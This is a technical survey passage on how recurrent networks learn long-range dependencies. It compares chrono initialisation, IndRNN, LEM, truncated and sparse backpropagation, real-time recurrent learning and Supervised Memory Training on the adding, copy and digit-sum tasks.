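Tallec and Ollivier tested this by training networks to output the previous character in a random sequence. Repeating characters or padding the sequence with blanks made this easy task hard for a simple network. Networks with a fixed, learned $g$ for each unit solved it when all the repeats had the same length, but not when the lengths varied. Gated networks solved both versions.

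The rule for the biases follows from how quickly the state fades. Without new content, a share $(1-g)^k \approx e^{-gk}$ of the state remains after $k$ steps, so the unit's memory lasts about $1/g$ steps. In an LSTM the forget gate plays the role of $1-g$. If the other inputs to the gate average out to zero, its value is the logistic function of its bias, and a bias of $\log u$ gives

$$f = \sigma(\log u) = \frac{u}{1+u} = 1 - \frac{1}{1+u}$$

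The unit then has a memory of $1+u$ steps. Chrono initialisation draws $u$ for each unit at random between 1 and $T_{\max}-1$, where $T_{\max}$ is the longest lag that the user expects. With the gates held at their starting values, the content of a cell fades as follows:

| Start | Forget-gate bias | Share kept at each step | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 0.731 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
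| Chrono, u = 10 | 2.3 | 0.909 | 0.00007 |
| Chrono, u = 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.37 |
| Chrono, u = 400 | 6.0 | 0.9975 | 0.78 |

The input gate gets the opposite bias, $-\log u$, so it starts at $1/(1+u)$. The input and forget gates then add up to 1, and the cell holds a weighted average of its recent inputs, so its value stays bounded. With a high forget-gate bias alone, the value could drift.

The tie between the gates has another benefit, which *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) identifies. Near a state of zero, the change in the cells over one step is approximately

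$$c_t - c_{t-1} \approx (1-f)\odot\big(-c_{t-1} + U_g\,(o \odot c_{t-1})\big)$$

where $U_g$ contains the random recurrent weights of the candidate and $o$ is the output gate. The memory lengths enter only through the factor in front. The scale of random weights at which small disturbances stop dying out therefore depends on the output gate's bias and not on the memory lengths, so a user can choose the two separately.

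Tallec and Ollivier compared chrono initialisation with a forget-gate bias of 1 in 128-unit LSTMs on the adding problem with one mark in each half. The networks with chrono initialisation learned faster at T = 200 and about seven times faster at T = 750. They also did much better on the copy task with delays of 500 and 2,000.

Chrono initialisation suits tasks with long lags better than other tasks. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) criticises it for giving too many units very long memories, and recommends it mainly when dependencies are long and sequences have nearly the same length, or when the user can tune $T_{\max}$ and the learning rate. Otherwise the paper favours drawing the starting gate values uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The chance that a unit's memory exceeds $m$ steps is then $1/m$, so in a network of 64 units, fewer than one on average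 would start with a memory of over 100 steps. With chrono initialisation and $T_{\max} = 400$, about 48 would. The adding problem meets the conditions for chrono initialisation almost perfectly, so it is a favourable test of the method.

### Sequences of thousands of steps

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, removed the connections between the hidden units of a layer. Each unit has a rectifier and a single recurrent weight $u$, which multiplies only the unit's own previous state. The error signal in a unit is then multiplied by at most $u$ at each step. Li and colleagues kept $u$ below $2^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the sequence length, so the signal can at most double over the whole sequence. At $T = 5{,}000$, the limit on $u$ is about 1.00014.

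Units exchange information only through another layer, so the network had two layers of 128 units, with about 17,000 weights in total. It learned the adding problem at T = 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. A one-layer LSTM with 67,000 weights and a one-layer network whose recurrent matrix started as the identity both had difficulty converging at T = 500 and failed at T = 1,000.

The network trained at T = 5,000 learned something close to the hand-built solution. Its first layer responded strongly at the marked steps, and one unit in the second layer accumulated the total. Li and colleagues then removed all the other units from the second layer and retrained only the output's one weight and one bias. The network still solved the task.

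Independent units also need little computation per step. *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (2019) repeats the adding experiment at T = 5,000 and reports that the network ran up to 12.9 times as fast as an optimised LSTM on sequences of 1,024 steps.

Rusch, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Long Expressive Memory for Sequence Modeling*, went to T = 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Their network, LEM, has two state vectors that feed into each other, and both use an update of the gated kind. For one of them it is

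$$z_n = (1-\Delta t_n)\odot z_{n-1} + \Delta t_n \odot \tanh(\ldots), \qquad \Delta t_n = \Delta t\;\sigma(\ldots)$$

The constant $\Delta t$ caps the gate. With $\Delta t = 0.01$, no unit can replace more than 1% of its state in one step, so each has a memory of at least about 100 steps. Rusch and colleagues proved that a distant step contributes a term of order $\Delta t^{3/2}$ to the gradient, regardless of the lag. This term does not vanish with distance, but it is small, about a millionth when $\Delta t = 0.0001$.

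The ordinary LSTM did not beat the mean predictor at any of the three lengths. With chrono initialisation it did much better at all of them, and at T = 10,000 only it and LEM, a network designed for long lags, beat the mean predictor. A network modelled on coupled oscillators was among those that failed at that length. Chrono initialisation changes only the LSTM's starting biases and adds no weights or computation.

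These experiments differ in the placement of the marks and in what they count as learning:

| Network | Longest T learned | Placement of the marks | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity start, Le and colleagues | 400, with difficulty | No rule given | Test error well below the baseline |
| Unitary, Arjovsky and colleagues | 400 (partly at 750) | One in each half | Error compared with 0.167 |
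| Path-SGD, Neyshabur and colleagues | 750 | No rule given | Test error rounds to 0 |
| LSTM with 30-step shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | As in the unitary experiments | Loss reaches zero |
| Independent units, Li and colleagues | 5,000 | No rule given | Converges to a small error |
| LEM and chrono LSTM, Rusch and colleagues | 10,000 | One in each half | Error below 0.167 |

None of them applied the original rule, which requires the error to stay within tolerance for 2,000 consecutive sequences. The entry for 10,000 steps uses the weakest standard, which only requires beating a model that always predicts the mean.

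### A controlled comparison of 720 runs

Kholodniak and Prokhorov tested starting biases against two common ways of adding noise during training. Dropout sets random elements of a vector to zero, and zoneout makes a random subset of units keep their previous values. Researchers use both to prevent overfitting, and zoneout was also meant to help the error signal travel.

The networks had one layer of 64 units. The experiments covered every combination of cell type (LSTM or GRU), conventional or chrono initialization, and six lengths. The lengths were T = 100, 200 and 400 for adding, and T = 30, 45 and 250 for recalling one of eight symbols. Each combination was run without noise and with dropout or zoneout in different placements, six for the LSTM and four for the GRU. With five random seeds per setting, there were 720 runs, each with up to 5,000 updates on batches of 32 new sequences.

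All 360 runs with a chrono start reached the criterion, a mean squared error below 0.01 for adding and all eight symbols correct for recall. Only 120 of the 360 runs with a conventional start (a forget-gate bias of 1 for the LSTM and an update gate at 0.5 for the GRU) did. PyTorch's own LSTM and GRU modules gave nearly the same results in 120 further runs without noise. All 60 chrono runs succeeded, as did 27 of the 60 conventional ones, the same number as in the main implementation.

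The user does not need to know the lag precisely. Kholodniak and Prokhorov repeated the runs without noise with $T_{\max}$ about four times too short or four times too long, and 119 of 120 runs succeeded. With the short setting at T = 400, even the slowest unit would initially keep only about 2% of its content over the whole sequence. Initialization therefore only has to bring the network near the required memory, and training can supply the rest.

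Dropout generally delayed learning. With conventional initialization, the GRU learned adding at T = 400 in all five runs without dropout or zoneout, but in none of the runs with two of the three kinds of dropout. With zoneout, the conventional GRU succeeded on recall at T = 30 in all five runs instead of two, but it learned adding at T = 400 more slowly. With chrono initialization, dropout and zoneout changed only the speed of learning. These experiments do not show whether either method protects against overfitting, because the adding runs used new sequences throughout and the recall task has only eight sequences at each length.

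None of the LSTM adding runs at T = 200 succeeded within 5,000 updates, but all did within 20,000. Other runs were also slow to learn. Kholodniak and Prokhorov reran 160 runs from the conditions in which some or all seeds had failed, at the two shorter lengths of each task. Of these, 25 had succeeded within 5,000 updates and 121 within 20,000. The LSTM without noise at T = 200 took a median of 8,100 updates, or about 260,000 sequences. On recall at T = 45, only three of five LSTMs without noise succeeded within 20,000 updates.

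### Predicting success from the early gradient

Kholodniak and Prokhorov also measured how strongly the final state responded to a small change in the input at each lag. A slope close to zero means that the response hardly fades with distance. The starting weights had a large effect on this slope:

| Network and start | Average fading per step of lag before training | Response of the answer to the first marked number after 100 updates (correct value: 1) |
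|---|---|---|
| GRU, conventional | 40% | 0.000000016 |
| LSTM, conventional | 17% | 0.0000057 |
| GRU, chrono | 4% | 0.0028 |
| LSTM, chrono | 4% | 0.0053 |

The chrono LSTM responded just as strongly to the distractors at that point. The early signal reached the marked steps, but the network had not yet learned to use the marks.

A flatter slope did not reliably predict which networks would learn. On the adding problem at T = 200 and T = 400, the conventional GRU succeeded even though its response faded about twice as steeply as that of the conventional LSTM, which did not succeed within 5,000 updates. Adding the slope to a statistical model that already included a run's settings and its loss after 100 updates barely improved the model's predictions of which settings would succeed.

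The slope might still show which seeds will succeed under the same settings. Kholodniak and Prokhorov compared pairs of runs that differed only in the seed, one successful and one not, and calculated how often the successful run had the flatter slope. This fraction, called the concordance, would be 0.5 by chance. It was 0.735 in the main grid, where they first noticed the pattern. When they fixed the test in advance and ran 15 new seeds for each of the 13 conditions with mixed outcomes, the concordance fell to 0.61.

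The concordance of 0.61 was distinguishable from chance (0.5) under one calculation but not the other. Its interval was 0.52 to 0.70 when the calculation allowed for the choice of conditions, but 0.48 to 0.74 when it allowed for the choice of seeds, which the conditions shared. In the LSTM adding conditions, the concordance ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, so the probe had no visible value for this network on this task.

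Kholodniak and Prokhorov used one optimiser, one learning rate and one noise rate for each method. They also chose the longest lengths so that most conventional networks would fail, which enlarges the contrast with the chrono start. They did not test a single high bias shared by all units, so the results do not show whether the spread of memory lengths matters or only the higher average. In the search by Le and colleagues, a common bias of 10 performed best at T = 400, which suggests that a single high value can work well.

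### Why published results disagree

The ordinary LSTM appears in nearly all these papers, usually as the network to beat, and its reported reach varies widely:

| Experiment | Hidden units | Training method | T | Result for the ordinary LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 100 | Gradient descent, best of nine learning rates | 400 | Learned, with difficulty |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 128 | RMSProp, 0.001 | 750 | Beat the baseline, error not near 0 |
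| Zhang and colleagues | 128 | Adam, best of four learning rates | 750 | Failed |
| Tallec and Ollivier | 128 | RMSProp, 0.001 | 750 | Learned, seven times slower than with a chrono start |
| Li and colleagues | 128 | Adam, 0.002 | 1,000 | Failed |
| Kholodniak and Prokhorov | 64 | Adam, 0.001 | 200 | Failed in 5,000 updates, learned in 20,000 |

The differences between these rows are as large as many of the reported improvements, so the designs cannot be ranked by comparing results across papers. Comparisons within one paper are safer but still depend on how much effort went into each network. Zhang and colleagues searched forget-gate biases for their LSTM, but only up to 5, which corresponds to a memory of about 150 steps. The LSTM's failure at T = 750 therefore does not show what it can do with a longer starting memory. Li and colleagues gave their own network two layers but each competing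 network only one.

Network size also has no single fair measure. Le and colleagues gave all networks the same number of hidden units, which gave the LSTM four times as many weights. *Complex Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks using Scaled Cayley Transform* (2018) instead gave all networks about 14,000 weights for its tests at T = 200 and T = 750. Matching weights favours designs that use few weights per hidden unit.

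The training data also differ. The 2018 unitary experiments and those of Le and colleagues used a fixed set of 100,000 sequences, so a network could lower its training error by fitting those particular sequences. Li and colleagues generated new sequences throughout training.

Copying results from other papers can also introduce errors. At T = 750, Neyshabur and colleagues list the unitary network and the LSTM with the same error as always predicting the mean, citing Arjovsky and colleagues, who had reported lower errors for both. Neyshabur and colleagues also rebuilt the network of Talathi and Vartak, whose initial recurrent matrix preserves the state along only one direction. Their version could not learn the task even at T = 200, although they list the original with an error of about 0.02 at T = 400.

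Results also depend on which runs a paper reports. Neyshabur and colleagues trained the ordinary identity-initialized network from ten random starts and showed one run that had not exploded. This favors the rival method but hides how often it fails. In Kholodniak and Prokhorov's grid, 13 of the 144 conditions had both successes and failures among five seeds, so a single run in any of those conditions could have given either outcome.

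## Training with a shortened or replaced error path

Nearly all the networks in the previous section learned with full backpropagation through time, which takes more time and memory as sequences get longer. Researchers have therefore tried to shorten the backward pass, send the error along a different route, or do without the backward pass.

### Truncated backpropagation

Truncated backpropagation stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. Usually, the training program splits a long sequence into pieces, passes the error back only within each piece, and updates the weights after each one. The hidden state still passes from piece to piece, so the forward computation is unchanged. If the loss comes only at the end of the sequence, the last piece is the only one with an error to pass back.

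The seven-step example shows the effect. Take the single-unit network that adds marked numbers and ignores the rest, but set its input weight to 0.5 instead of 1. It stores 0.35 at step 2 and adds 0.4 at step 5, so its answer is 0.75 instead of 1.5. With a loss of half the squared error, the error signal is −0.75, and since the recurrent weight is 1, it stays −0.75 at every step it reaches. A cut after three steps lets it reach only steps 7, 6 and 5:

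| Weight | Full gradient | Gradient with a cut after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input weight | −0.75 × (0.7 + 0.8) = −1.125 | −0.75 × 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Recurrent weight | −1.91 | −1.39 |

The 0.7 no longer contributes to the input weight's gradient, but the 0.35 that the network stored for it at step 2 is still in the state at step 5, where the training program treats it as a constant. Training with the truncated gradient can therefore still teach the network to keep what it has stored, but not how to store the 0.7 in the first place.

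The network can sometimes learn to store the first number anyway, because it uses the same weights at every step. Raising the input weight to store more of the 0.8 also makes it store more of the next sequence's first number. What the network learns about the mark also applies to the first number, even though no error ever reaches the step where that number arrived.

Whether a shortened error path works depends on where the marks fall. In the original task, both marked numbers have a lag of at least T/2. If the error travels back T/2 steps or fewer, it never reaches a marked number, and the weights that handle the input learn only from distractors. In an easier form with one mark in each half, the error often reaches the second number. Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2018) used this form with T = 200 in *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*. When the error traveled back only 20 steps, it reached the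 second number in a fifth of the sequences and never reached the first. Their LSTM still got a test loss of 0.0011. They call this loss cross-entropy, but the target is a real number, so it is probably a mean squared error. A network that used only the second number could not get below 0.083, so this one must have been using both.

This result contradicts the common claim that truncated backpropagation fails on simple tasks such as copying and adding, which Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2017) make in *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*, an earlier version of the work. Their results support the claim for copying but not for adding. In the copy task every symbol has the same long lag, so the network gets no practice at short lags. With backpropagation truncated to 20 steps, the LSTM recalled 30.5% of the symbols at a delay of 100, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It probably beat guessing because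 its state happened to retain some information that the network learned to read out in the last few steps.

Most of the alternatives to full backpropagation have not faced the adding problem at all:

| Method | Route of the error | Adding problem | Other tests of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attentive backtracking | Jumps to a few saved states | T = 200 and 400 | Copying with delays up to 300 |
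| Auxiliary losses | Short passes from extra losses along the sequence | No | Images read pixel by pixel |
| Influence matrix, with predictive coding | Forward, alongside the state | No | Copying after 10 steps |
| Immediate derivatives | One step only | No | None at long lags |
| Supervised Memory Training | Through a Transformer, then single transitions | No | Retrieving one symbol, copying in reverse |

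### Jumping back to a few remembered states

Sparse attentive backtracking adds a list of past hidden states to an LSTM. The program saves, for example, every tenth state. At each step the network does the following:

1. The LSTM computes a provisional new state.
2. A small network gives every saved state a score for its relevance to the provisional state.
3. The program keeps only the highest scores, up to a fixed number. It subtracts the next-highest score from all of them, sets negative results to 0, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. With scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2 and a limit of two, the weights are 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0.
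4. The network adds the weighted average of the chosen states to the provisional state.

The error then goes back a few steps along the ordinary chain and also jumps directly to the chosen states, going back a few more steps from each. The number of steps it must pass through therefore depends on the number of jumps instead of the lag. In one of the 2017 settings for T = 400, the program saved every tenth state and ran each short backward pass for ten steps. This is just long enough to reach a marked number, which can arrive up to nine steps before the next saved state.

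The 2018 results on the adding problem, with 128 hidden units in every network, were:

| Training method | Test loss, T = 200 | Test loss, T = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | 0.0000046 | 0.00000016 |
| Truncated after 20 steps | 0.0011 | – |
| Truncated after 50 steps | 0.0003 | – |
| Truncated after 100 steps | – | 0.00068 |
| Sparse attentive backtracking, ten states, ten steps | 0.0000020 | 0.000010 |

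Every entry is far below the usual threshold of 0.01, so all the methods learned the task and differ only in how precisely they add. At T = 400, sparse attentive backtracking was about 70 times more accurate than truncation, and full backpropagation was about 60 times more accurate than sparse attentive backtracking.

The copy task separated the methods much more clearly. The figures are the share of the ten symbols that the network recalled correctly:

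| Training method | Delay 100 | Delay 200 | Delay 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | 99.8% | 56.0% | 35.9% |
| Truncated after 20 steps | 30.5% | 35.8% | 25.7% |
| Sparse attentive backtracking, best setting | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

An LSTM that could attend to all its past states, trained with full backpropagation, also reached 100% at all three delays. But it did worse when Ke and colleagues trained the networks at a delay of 100 and tested them at longer ones. At a delay of 400, it recalled 20% of the symbols, compared with 21% for an ordinary LSTM and 75% for the network with sparse backtracking, which still recalled 41% at a delay of 5,000.

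Choosing only a few past states seems to matter for learning. A variant that attended to every past state but used truncated updates recalled only 40.5% on the copy task, even after a search over learning rates. The short backward pass around each chosen state mattered less. Without it, the network recalled 98.3% with five chosen states and 99.6% with ten, but only 49% with one. On the adding problem at T = 200, removing this backward pass made almost no difference.

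This network, like that of Dobson and Ragni, whose state grows with the sequence, does not have to compress the past. It can look up the states around the marked steps at the end of an adding sequence instead of holding the numbers throughout, so its success is mainly evidence about credit assignment.

On text the differences between the methods were much smaller. The networks had 1,000 hidden units and predicted the next character in two standard collections, the Penn Treebank and Text8 (Wikipedia text). The scores are bits per character:

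| Training method | Penn Treebank | Text8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| Truncated after 1 step | 1.47 | – |
| Truncated after 5 steps | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| Truncated after 20 steps | 1.40 | – |
| Sparse attentive backtracking, best setting | 1.37 | 1.44 |

Here "full" backpropagation covers one whole training sequence, which was 100 characters for the Penn Treebank and 180 for Text8, so this strongest competitor was itself truncated relative to the length of the text. Ke and colleagues write that their method beat full backpropagation on Text8, but their table shows the opposite. The gap of 0.02 is small compared with the change in full backpropagation's own Text8 score, which went from 1.51 in the 2017 version to 1.42 in the 2018 version.

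### Extra losses along the way

If the error from the final loss cannot reach the early steps, training can add other losses closer to them. Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, chose a random position in each sequence and attached a second network there, which started from the main network's state. This network either reconstructed a stretch of the input from before that position or, in another version, predicted the stretch that followed. Neither task needs labels. The main LSTM first trained on the extra loss alone for 100 passes through the data, and then on the sum of the extra loss and the final loss. The errors from both losses went back at most 300 steps.

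They tested the method by having the network read each image one pixel at a time and classify it after the last pixel. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly. In the shuffled version, every image has its pixels rearranged in the same random order.

| Network | Handwritten digits (784 steps) | Same digits, shuffled | Small photographs (1,024 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
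| LSTM, full backpropagation | 98.3 | 89.4 | 58.8 |
| LSTM, truncated after 300 steps | 11.3 | 88.8 | 49.0 |
| Truncated, with reconstruction loss | 96.4 | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Truncated, with prediction loss | 95.4 | 92.5 | 64.7 |

Truncation badly hurt performance on the digits in their normal order but did almost no harm once the pixels were shuffled. Trinh and colleagues attribute the failure to the last 300 pixels being mostly background. Shuffling spreads the informative pixels over the whole sequence, so the error always reaches some of them. Similarly, truncation does little damage on the adding problem when a marked number often falls near the end of the sequence.

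The extra losses also made it possible to send the real error back through far fewer steps. On the photographs, networks that sent it back only 50 steps were nearly as accurate as networks trained on the full path. The reconstruction network reached 46.1% when the real error went back one step and 37.7% when it did not change the main LSTM at all, while guessing gives 10%. On sequences of about 9,000 steps from larger photographs, an LSTM with full backpropagation did no better than guessing, and beyond 12,000 steps it ran out of memory. The truncated networks with extra losses could still be trained at about 16,000 steps.

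Trinh and colleagues did not try the adding problem, and their method would probably help less there. The numbers in an adding sequence are independent random draws, so a network trained to predict the next one can do no better than always guessing 1/2 and has almost nothing to learn. Reconstruction does teach a network to store its input, but almost all of that input is distractors. In an image, by contrast, neighbouring pixels are related, and a good summary of the past is useful for both the extra loss and the main one.

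### Carrying the gradient forward

Real-time recurrent learning avoids the backward pass by carrying an influence matrix $M_t$ alongside the hidden state. The matrix records how much each entry of the state would change if each weight were raised slightly. The program updates it at every step:

$$M_t = \frac{\partial^{+} h_t}{\partial \theta} + J_t\,M_{t-1}$$

The first term is the weight's direct effect at this step. The second is its effect through all earlier steps, carried forward by the Jacobian $J_t$. When an error arrives, the program multiplies it by the current matrix to get the gradient.

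The earlier digit-sum example, with the digits 2, 1 and 3, a recurrent weight of 0.5 and an input weight of 1, works out as follows:

| Step | Digit | Hidden state | Influence of the recurrent weight | Influence of the input weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 |

The final error of −2 gives gradients of −2 × 3 = −6 and −2 × 4 = −8, the same as the backward pass gave. The gradient therefore also vanishes in the same way, since each pass through the recurrent weight of 0.5 halves the first digit's contribution to the matrix.

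The program no longer has to store past states, but the matrix is large. A fully connected layer of 128 units has 16,384 recurrent weights, so the matrix needs about 2.1 million entries for those weights, and each update takes about 268 million multiplications. Backpropagation through time stores 128 numbers per step, so it would need more memory only on sequences of over 16,000 steps. If each unit feeds only itself, memory and computation fall sharply because the program tracks only each unit's own weights. The 1997 LSTM algorithm was related to this method but carried forward only a few derivatives with each memory cell.

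*Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (Potter and Rhodes, 2026) combines the influence matrix with temporal predictive coding, a training method that comes from theories of the brain. The recurrent network first predicts its next state. An iterative search then adjusts that state to fit both the prediction and the correct output, and each weight learns from the remaining mismatch next to it. These updates need no separate backward pass, which suits chips that keep memory and computation together. But standard temporal predictive coding treats the previous state as fixed, so it assigns credit over only one step, like backpropagation truncated to one step.

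Their copy task asked a network of 128 tanh units to repeat a list of 30 digits with a delay of 10 steps. Means over five seeds were:

| Training method | Validation accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, one step | 39.8% | 1.652 |
| Predictive coding, standard | 39.8% | 1.652 |
| Backpropagation through time | 99.99% | 0.055 |
| Predictive coding with the influence matrix | 99.99% | 0.055 |

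The 39.8% overstates what the one-step methods learned. A quarter of the 40 target positions are padding, and a network that got those right and guessed among nine digits at the rest would have a loss of 0.75 × ln 9, or 1.648, which is almost exactly the loss of the one-step methods. The influence matrix restored the missing credit, but the lag was only 10 steps, and plain backpropagation through time also succeeds at that lag.

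The same four methods differed much less at predicting Wikipedia text one byte at a time. The one-step methods reached 2.02 bits per byte on validation data, and the two methods with full credit reached 1.86. Each unit in these networks fed back only to itself, which made the exact matrix practical to compute. The gap widened again in English–French translation, where the network reads the whole source sentence before it produces any output. The one-step methods scored below 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation where higher is better, and the others scored about 20.

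Tanase, Gould and Seely (2026), in *Persistence, Exposure, and Credit Routing in Linear Temporal Predictive Coding*, explain why the local rule does badly at long lags. At each step the search keeps a share $p$ of what the recurrence proposes and turns the remaining share, $1-p$, into a mismatch from which the weights can learn. If a stored value stays in one direction of the state, the mismatch it produces after $n$ steps is proportional to

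$$(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}$$

A large $p$ preserves the value but leaves almost no mismatch, while a small $p$ leaves a larger mismatch but loses the value. Even with the best choice of $p$, the factor falls roughly as $1/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, and at a lag of 100 it is at most 0.0037. A network can avoid this trade-off by holding the value in a high-persistence direction and moving it at the last step into a direction where it produces a mismatch.

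Tanase and colleagues tested whether a network could learn this on a task somewhat like the adding problem. The network received one random number, then four random distractors, and had to report the first number at the next step. Across 15 seeds, the median test error was 0.0055 when the error was propagated back through the whole sequence. With the local rule it was 0.97, close to the 1.0 that a network with no information would get, although weights that solve the task existed in both cases.

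### When the immediate term is enough

Shalev-Merin (2026), in *Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation*, drops the carried term $J_t M_{t-1}$ and finds that it is unnecessary in some settings. This leaves the same one-step gradient that failed on the copy task of Potter and Rhodes.

The experiments require a network to adjust, while it is running, to data that have changed since its original training. The main case uses recordings from movement areas of primate brains, made with electrodes that had drifted over seven months. The network adapted on the first half of a new session and was then tested on the second half without further learning. With the Adam optimiser, it recovered 37.6% using immediate derivatives and 37.3% using a gradient that went back 200 steps, over 20 seeds. An equivalence test put the difference within three percentage points. For 1,024 units,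 immediate derivatives need 12.6 megabytes, compared with 12.9 gigabytes for the full influence matrix.

The results varied more in other settings. When adaptation used 80% of the session, the longer gradient was 8.6 points ahead with Adam, but the interval around that lead included zero. With LARS, an optimiser that scales each layer's update separately, the longer gradient led by 17 to 27 points, partly because the short method hardly worked with LARS.

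None of these tasks depends on one distant input. The synthetic tests used a sine wave and a chaotic system whose parameters shift, and the recent past is enough to predict a sine wave far ahead. The network also started with weights already trained on a similar task. The adding problem has neither advantage. With one mark in each half at T = 200, an immediate gradient at the last step would reach a marked number in only 1% of sequences. Shalev-Merin says that the experiments do not test longer dependencies.

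### Learning single transitions from a Transformer

The methods above still train a recurrent network by running it through the sequence. Kumar and Isola (2026), in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, avoid this for most of training with a method called Supervised Memory Training. A Transformer supplies a target memory for every step, so the recurrent network only has to learn single transitions, from one memory and the next input to the next memory.

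A Transformer encoder reads the inputs up to step $t$ and compresses them into a fixed-size memory. A Transformer decoder receives that memory and the later inputs, and must produce the later outputs. In the seven-step adding example, the decoder would get the memory after step 4 and the inputs of steps 5 to 7, and could answer 1.5 only if the memory contained the 0.7. The recurrent network then learns to update the memory from 0.7 to 1.5 when a marked 0.8 arrives, and to keep it at 0.7 when an unmarked 0.9 arrives. The error reaches step 2 through the Transformers in a number of operations that does not grow with the lag.

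The training loss is the sum of the decoder's error, the recurrent network's error on single transitions, and a small term that keeps the memories from all becoming the same. The transition error also trains the encoder to produce memories that the recurrent network can update from one step to the next.

In this first phase, the recurrent network learns from the teacher's memories, but in use it must work from its own, so small errors build up over a long sum. A short second phase therefore runs the network on its own memories and trains it to return to the teacher's. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, the test loss for predicting one character at a time was 2.5 after the first phase alone, 2.0 after the second phase alone, and 0.5 after both. The second phase took 300 updates, compared with 150,000 for the first.

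In the retrieval test, the network must output the symbol that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. For example, if the marker is 0, the answer after 3, 4, 0, 2, 1, 3, 1, 0 is 2. Kumar and Isola varied the length of the sequence and the share of training answers replaced with random ones. Backpropagation through time had more trouble with longer sequences, even though the task requires remembering only one symbol. The new method's performance did not seem to depend on length. It also beat backpropagation through time in every setting of four other synthetic tasks, although it did not solve the one that required recalling which value belonged to which key.

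The recurrent network in these tests updated its memory with a Transformer block and had no gates, so the comparison does not show how an LSTM with a well-chosen starting bias would have done at the same lengths. The method failed to train ordinary stacked LSTMs and GRUs, which most work on the adding problem uses. Kumar and Isola attribute this failure to the networks' layered memory, which cannot reach every state the encoder proposes. Gated networks with Transformer blocks inside did learn.

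Another retrieval experiment shortened the stretch of future outputs that the decoder had to predict. When this stretch was too short to include the answer, the early memories received no direct error, much as in truncated backpropagation. The network still learned, as long as the transition loss could change the encoder. Each update then passes information one step further back, so a lag of $T$ steps needs at least $T$ updates. On the stories and on images, a longer stretch helped much more than this indirect learning.

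On the stories, the gains from Supervised Memory Training were mainly in speed. It needed about as much data as backpropagation through time to reach a given loss, but far fewer sequential operations. On handwritten digits generated pixel by pixel, where strokes depend on pixels hundreds of steps back, it also needed less data. ParaRNN, which runs an approximation of backpropagation through time in parallel, roughly matched Supervised Memory Training on the stories but did much worse on the digits. Truncated backpropagation did not significantly improve on full backpropagation for the stories at any truncation length.

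Kumar and Isola tested retrieval rather than a sum, and retrieval is easier in one respect because the answer is one of a few symbols. When they trained a version whose memory held only two numbers, the encoder mapped every sequence to one of a few separate states, and the recurrent network learned to move between them. The real-valued total in the adding problem has no such separate states, so the second phase would have to keep the drift small over the whole lag.

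## Summing many digits

In a digit-sum task every digit counts, so the network has no distractors to filter out, but it must update its total at every step, and each update can add an error. The answer also grows with the sequence. The sum of 20 digits can be as high as 180, and 1,000 random digits add up to about 4,500, whereas the answer in the adding problem stays between 0 and 2 at any length.

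### Many small contributions

A digit drawn evenly from 0 to 9 has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25. For $n$ digits the mean predictor answers $4.5n$. A network that has retained $k$ of them can get its expected squared error down to

$$8.25\,(n-k)$$

For 20 digits the baseline is therefore 165, and each digit the network remembers removes a twentieth of it, so a network that remembers only the last ten digits halves the error. Beating the mean predictor is even weaker evidence of long memory here than in the adding problem. Learning also starts more easily, because the network has no marker to discover and always has some digits at short lags. What it learns about the value of each digit from these recent inputs also applies to earlier ones.

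Getting the total exactly right is much harder. A linear unit with a recurrent weight of 0.99 keeps 83% of a digit over 19 steps. With the best possible readout, its squared error on 20 digits is 0.55, or 0.3% of the baseline, but only about half of its totals would be right after rounding to the nearest whole number.

### Four handwritten digits in a row

Pulver and Lyu (2016), in *LSTM with Working Memory*, trained a network to recognize digits in images and add them. They placed four images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, side by side and fed the strip to the network one column of pixels at a time. The sequence has 112 steps, 28 per image, followed by three placeholder steps. The network outputs the sum only at the end, as a tens digit and a units digit, each chosen from ten symbols. The error has to propagate back at least 84 steps to reach the first image.

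They trained four networks, each with two layers of 128 units, and counted correct sums among 10,000 test sequences:

| Network | Correct sums | Accuracy per digit, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, tanh | 8,864 | 97.0% |
| Modified LSTM, tanh | 8,820 | 96.9% |
| LSTM, logarithmic curve | 8,972 | 97.3% |
| Modified LSTM, logarithmic curve | 9,015 | 97.4% |

The best constant guess is 18, which is right about 6.7% of the time because 670 of the 10,000 possible sequences of four digits add up to it. A network that identified three digits correctly but had no information about the fourth would be right only 10% of the time, because ten totals would be equally likely. All four networks must therefore have carried information from the first image to the end.

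The last column of the table is the fourth root of the accuracy on sums, which is the single-digit accuracy that would produce these results if the network added perfectly and misread each image independently. Pulver and Lyu also trained networks to recognise one digit at a time, and these got between 9,600 and 9,712 of 10,000 right. This range is close to the one in the last column, so misreading may explain most of the wrong sums. The comparison is loose because the single-digit networks had layers of only 32 or 33 units. Networks with 128 units per layer might read single digits better, and some of the errors on sums would then come from memory or addition.

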